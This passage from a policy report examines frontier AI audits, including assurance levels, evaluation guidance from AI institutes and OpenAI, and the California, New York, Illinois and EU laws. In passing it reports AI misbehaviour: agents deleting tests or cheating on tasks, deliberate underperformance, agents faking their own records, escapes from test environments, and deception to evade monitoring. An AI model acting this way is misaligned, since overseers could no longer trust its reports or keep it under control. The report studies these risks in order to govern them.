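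Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits of frontier AI start at AAL-1 now, and that the few most advanced developers soon move up to AAL-2. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if companies and funders soon invested heavily. They suggest that AAL-4 could be used, among other things, to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

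On this scale, METR's ten days with Claude Opus 5.5 were AAL-1 at most. METR's later position inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems and staff, is much closer to AAL-2.

An audit's assurance level describes the strength of the evidence, not the quality of the company, so an AAL-2 audit could conclude with moderate confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. Officials therefore need both the level and the finding, and a developer that advertises only the level tells them very little about its safeguards.

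### Why the audit covers the company as well as the model

An accurate audit of one model can still give a wrong picture of the company that built it. The developer may have submitted its best-behaved product while its staff use a less restrained internal model with wider permissions. It may give the product a new tool or a looser filter a week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may carry it out when a program splits the work into many small steps. Even if the public product is well guarded, the company may store the weights insecurely, and a thief could then run the model without any safeguards.

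Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes abstraction errors. To avoid them, auditors should examine a company's systems, its computing hardware and its decision-making together. Records of computing use can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned. Knowing who wrote an internal document, and what pressure they were under, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

In this approach, the auditor also states the conditions under which a conclusion holds, and the conclusion lapses when they change. For example, a two-year-old certificate would not count as proof for a coding agent that its developer updates every month.

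### What the AI institutes agree on

Government institutes have concentrated on how to run and report a test. Nine countries and the European Union cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agree that evaluators should:

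- specify the purpose of a test before developing or running it
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- check the results for faults, for example by reading transcripts
- estimate the uncertainty, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

Members and companies had not agreed on how much detail evaluators should publish, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

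The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* turns part of this list into instructions for tests that software grades automatically. It tells evaluators to define in advance what the test should measure, explain why the chosen benchmark measures it, and compare the automatic grader with human judgement on a sample of answers. Evaluators should also record any changes they make to prompts or scoring along the way. The document warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can easily score.

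For alignment, the main problem with the document is that it covers mostly capability tests. It excludes, among other subjects, attacks on safeguards and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. An institute that followed it could soundly measure whether an agent can repair a bug, but would have no instructions for measuring how often the agent deletes the test instead.

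Canada has published the fullest advice on reporting. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. An evaluator would need roughly 1,250 questions per model to tell the two apart reliably.

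The Canadian advice also varies how much detail each group of readers gets. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more sensitive material, and the developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. Evaluators should keep dangerous questions and successful attacks on safeguards out of public reports, and hold back part of each test set so that developers cannot train on it. If they withhold a dataset, they should still explain how they made and checked it, which would let an official judge its quality without reading the questions.

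### OpenAI's playbook

Developers are trying to shape these standards too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state which of three claims a test supports: what a model can do at its best, how it compares with other models, or how well its safeguards resist attack. The choice affects how evaluators should set up the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions.

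A weak test setup can make a model look less capable than it is. In one of the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the larger budget. Under the playbook, evaluators should describe such a score as a lower bound.

It also asks evaluators to explain how they checked for distortions, including cheating, refusals, faulty tasks, questions the model has already seen, and deliberate underperformance. When METR discounted the tasks on which GPT-5.4 had cheated, its estimate of the model's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6.

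In its playbook, OpenAI advises the people who test its products to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. This makes sense for estimating what customers could do with an OpenAI model. But OpenAI also suggests the Codex command-line program as a shared harness for comparing different companies' coding agents, which could favour models that OpenAI trained to work with it. OpenAI's incentives are mixed, though, because drawing out a model's best performance also makes it look more dangerous.

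OpenAI writes in a footnote that the post does not try to resolve how third parties should evaluate misalignment. The network's guide does not resolve this either. An official who asks for a test "in line with best practice" will get better evidence about capability, but has to specify the alignment test separately.

### Legal duties compared

Most of the laws make developers publish documents about their own conduct. The table also includes two California laws about auditors because they will affect who can check those documents.

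| Rule and status in December 2026 | Who must show what | To whom | Who checks | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models: how they assess and reduce serious risks | The EU AI Office | The AI Office, which can test models itself | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
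| California SB 53 (in force) | Large developers: a safety framework, and a risk summary for each new model | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | The Attorney General, with no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers: much the same as in California | The public and the state | A state office and the Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
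| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, with audits from 2028) | Large developers: much the same, plus a yearly audit | The public, the emergency management agency and the Attorney General | An independent auditor and the Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, for violations in general |
| California SB 813 (from January 2027) | Auditors that want state recognition: expertise and independence | The Government Operations Agency | The agency | Possible loss of recognition |
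| California AB 1405 (registry due by January 2029) | Auditors: their details, and a signed statement with each audit | The agency and the audited company | The agency | Removal from the registry, and referral to the Attorney General |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies: internal controls and an external auditor | No legal duty to report | The auditor that each company hires | None in law |

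Only the rules in the first two rows bind developers today. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is not an accident of the setup), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can get it again). Brundage and colleagues also found that the code fully covers unintended behaviour by AI systems, while the California and New York laws cover it only in part.

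U.S. federal law adds little to this. The FRONTIER Act is a bill, so it imposes no duties unless Congress passes it. The Federal Trade Commission already enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, which covers claims about safety. Its inquiry into AI developers is not a finding that any of them misled the public.

### What SB 53 makes a developer prove

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which they can do in a system card.

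SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material chance that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have helped with weapons of mass destruction, committed crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Ordinary misalignment, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's tests, falls well short of this definition and breaks no rule in the law.

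One part of the law does deal directly with alignment. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own records during the July hacking test, which was not designed to provoke deception. Whether that had to be reported would depend on how strongly it indicated increased catastrophic risk, and a company and a regulator could easily disagree about that.

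SB 53 lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must address, including the use of third parties and risks from models that only the company's staff use. But it sets no minimum standard for any of them, so the developer writes the rules that it can later be fined for breaking. Violations are therefore easier to catch when a company's rules are strict than when they are vague.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that OpenAI has responded to this incentive. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, separately from its older Preparedness Framework. According to the group, the older document commits OpenAI to working with third parties on tests, while the new one says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input". The new one also applies largely to models released outside the company.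 The group did not show that fear of fines was OpenAI's motive, and a false statement about the older framework could still be illegal. Officials comparing developers should still check which of each company's documents are legally enforceable.

### Illinois and the compulsory audit

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) shows that the law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's law and New York's amended RAISE Act. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states allow only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

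The main novelty of Illinois SB 315 is its audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that developers with revenue above $500 million will have to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a shift from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the duty to have a framework also takes effect in the second of the law's two phases, so auditors and developers will be learning the rules at the same time.

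The audit will produce evidence about a developer's practice, such as whether it tested its model when it promised to or released one without the sign-off its framework requires. Such a check would have been useful when OpenAI and Anthropic broke or altered promises. But a company can comply perfectly with a weak framework, and an accurate audit report would then reassure readers too much. The developer also hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did under the old system.

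Law firms disagree about whether the state laws are converging. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common model taking shape. The duties are similar enough that a developer could probably write one framework for all three states. This would also help officials, who could compare companies using the same kinds of documents.

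### California's rules for auditors

California is trying to establish who is fit to carry out audits, but has not made them compulsory. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations". The office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

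The law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, lets a recognised auditor charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an auditor is free of the company's control, and must write procedures for suspending auditors that misrepresent facts or neglect their own cybersecurity.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft of the law would have created a presumption in some lawsuits that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Developers therefore have less reason to volunteer for an audit, but they also lose a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor.

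CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a companion law that sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell a covered AI audit in California without registering. Members of the public can report misconduct by registered auditors, and auditors cannot prevent their employees from whistleblowing. The registry opens as much as a year after Illinois's first audits are due, so early auditors in Illinois may have little official guidance on what a good audit looks like.

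### How penalties change the value of a developer's word

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. The ban is not limited to published documents, so it may cover what a company tells an outside reviewer in private. If so, it would strengthen evidence such as the assurance checklist METR used at Anthropic, which consisted largely of the company's answers.

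How much stronger the evidence becomes depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of exposure, as in the earlier audit example. If a false safety claim would earn a developer $50 million unless someone exposes it, and the fine is *P* million dollars, lying pays on average whenever the chance of being caught is below

50 / (50 + *P*).

Under SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, lying is profitable unless the chance of being caught is above 98%. If the company repeats the claim in 20 statements and the court counts each as a violation, that threshold falls to 71%. The EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover would allow a $600 million fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover, so an 8% chance of being caught would be enough to deter the lie. A court or regulator would not always impose the maximum, but the formula also leaves out the lawsuits, lost customers and embarrassment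 that exposure brings.

An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that legislators softened the bill as it advanced. They reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted company statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The final penalty clause also names only large developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to smaller frontier developers too.

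The good-faith exemption protects honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's wrong answer to METR about pressure on the model's written reasoning. It could also reward a company for not checking its claims. But the exemption covers only statements that are reasonable as well as sincere, so a standard can make the law stricter without any change to its text. If accepted guidance tells evaluators to compare an automatic grader with human judgement, a developer that skipped this step would find it harder to call its claim reasonable.

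SB 53 similarly limits redactions. A developer may remove trade secrets or security details from a document the law requires, but it must keep the full text for five years and, as far as it can, describe what kind of material it removed and why. An investigator could later compare the two versions, which discourages companies from using confidentiality claims to hide bad results.

A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that companies will avoid trouble by talking less about catastrophic risk. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, where silence carries no penalty. Developers cannot skip the required reports, though they can keep them short and vague. Officials may therefore get fewer but more reliable statements from developers.

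### Whistleblowers

Fines deter developers from lying only if someone discovers the lie, and often only staff can. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It also forbids contracts that prevent such reports, which restricts agreements like those that kept former OpenAI staff quiet about the company's computing promise.

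Suppose five employees know that a safety claim is false, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 41%, and it rises to 67% if legal protection raises each person's chance to 20%. Neither chance is high enough to deter the $50 million lie if the fine is $1 million, but both are far above the 8% needed to deter it under the larger EU fine. Penalties and legal protection work much better together than alone.

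If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who filed a report monthly updates on any investigation, and tell their directors about the reports each quarter. A director accused in a report does not receive that report.

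The law's whistleblower section covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, though older California law protects other staff who report illegal conduct. The section protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, but does not list outside evaluators or journalists. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed after contact with outside safety organisations could not rely on it for that contact alone, whoever is right about the facts. An embedded evaluator should therefore know which of its conversations with staff the law protects, and help staff reach the Attorney General when a conversation is not protected.

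### The attorneys general's terms for OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting from a company under nonprofit control to a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose. Before it did, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have objected, secured 20 concessions. Two of these concessions go beyond anything in SB 53, because they govern how OpenAI makes decisions as well as what it publishes.

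On safety and security questions, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not the financial interests of shareholders. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission and give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

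Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Zico Kolter, who chairs it, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He also said the company had not resisted. Trial testimony is better evidence than a press release because lying under oath is a crime, but Kolter gave no details that outsiders could check.

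Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is independent enough or has enough help. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's, although the terms required a second such director within a year of the restructuring. The group found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. OpenAI had not said which decisions count as "safety and security", or whether the committee knew of earlier escapes from test environments before the attack on Hugging Face. The group campaigned against the restructuring, and the lack of public evidence does not prove that the committee is weak. The attorneys general are better placed to find out, and the company could answer several of these questions in its yearly report.

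### Objections and replies

Critics of compulsory audits worry that the audits will turn into checklists. An auditor can confirm that every required document exists without learning whether the agent behaves well, and companies will improve whatever is on the list. OpenAI's narrower framework suggests that this worry is reasonable, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada also warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors should choose their own methods, widen the scope when something looks wrong, and keep their criteria hidden from companies that might train their models to meet them. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A checklist still has some value, since it would expose a company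 that skips its own release procedure.

A second worry is that auditors will come to serve the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. California legislators accepted much weaker limits in AB 1405. An earlier draft barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, but according to CalMatters, the final version bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there while the audit is under way. SB 813's rule against fees that depend on the result resembles one part of the Gujarat reform, but the bill lacks that reform's random assignment of auditors and surprise re-checks.

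The hardest objection to answer is that governments are setting standards before the science exists. The institutes have not settled how to test an AI system as a whole, and neither their guide nor OpenAI's playbook explains how to test for misalignment. A rule that required today's tests could make companies keep running them after models have learned to recognise them.

California's agency must regularly review its criteria for auditors, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's main definitions every year from January 2027. Standards can set the requirements that researchers already agree on, such as stating an evaluation's purpose, reporting its uncertainty and disclosing who paid for it, and leave the passing score to each buyer. Until a standard exists, each developer decides for itself what counts as a pass.

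The first certificates will probably cover capability, because capability tests are further along than alignment tests, and a developer could mislead people by advertising one as proof that its model is safe. SB 813 guards against a similar misunderstanding by requiring the agency to state prominently that its criteria do not amount to state endorsement of any AI system. A certificate could likewise state plainly that nobody tested how the model behaves when it thinks it is unobserved.
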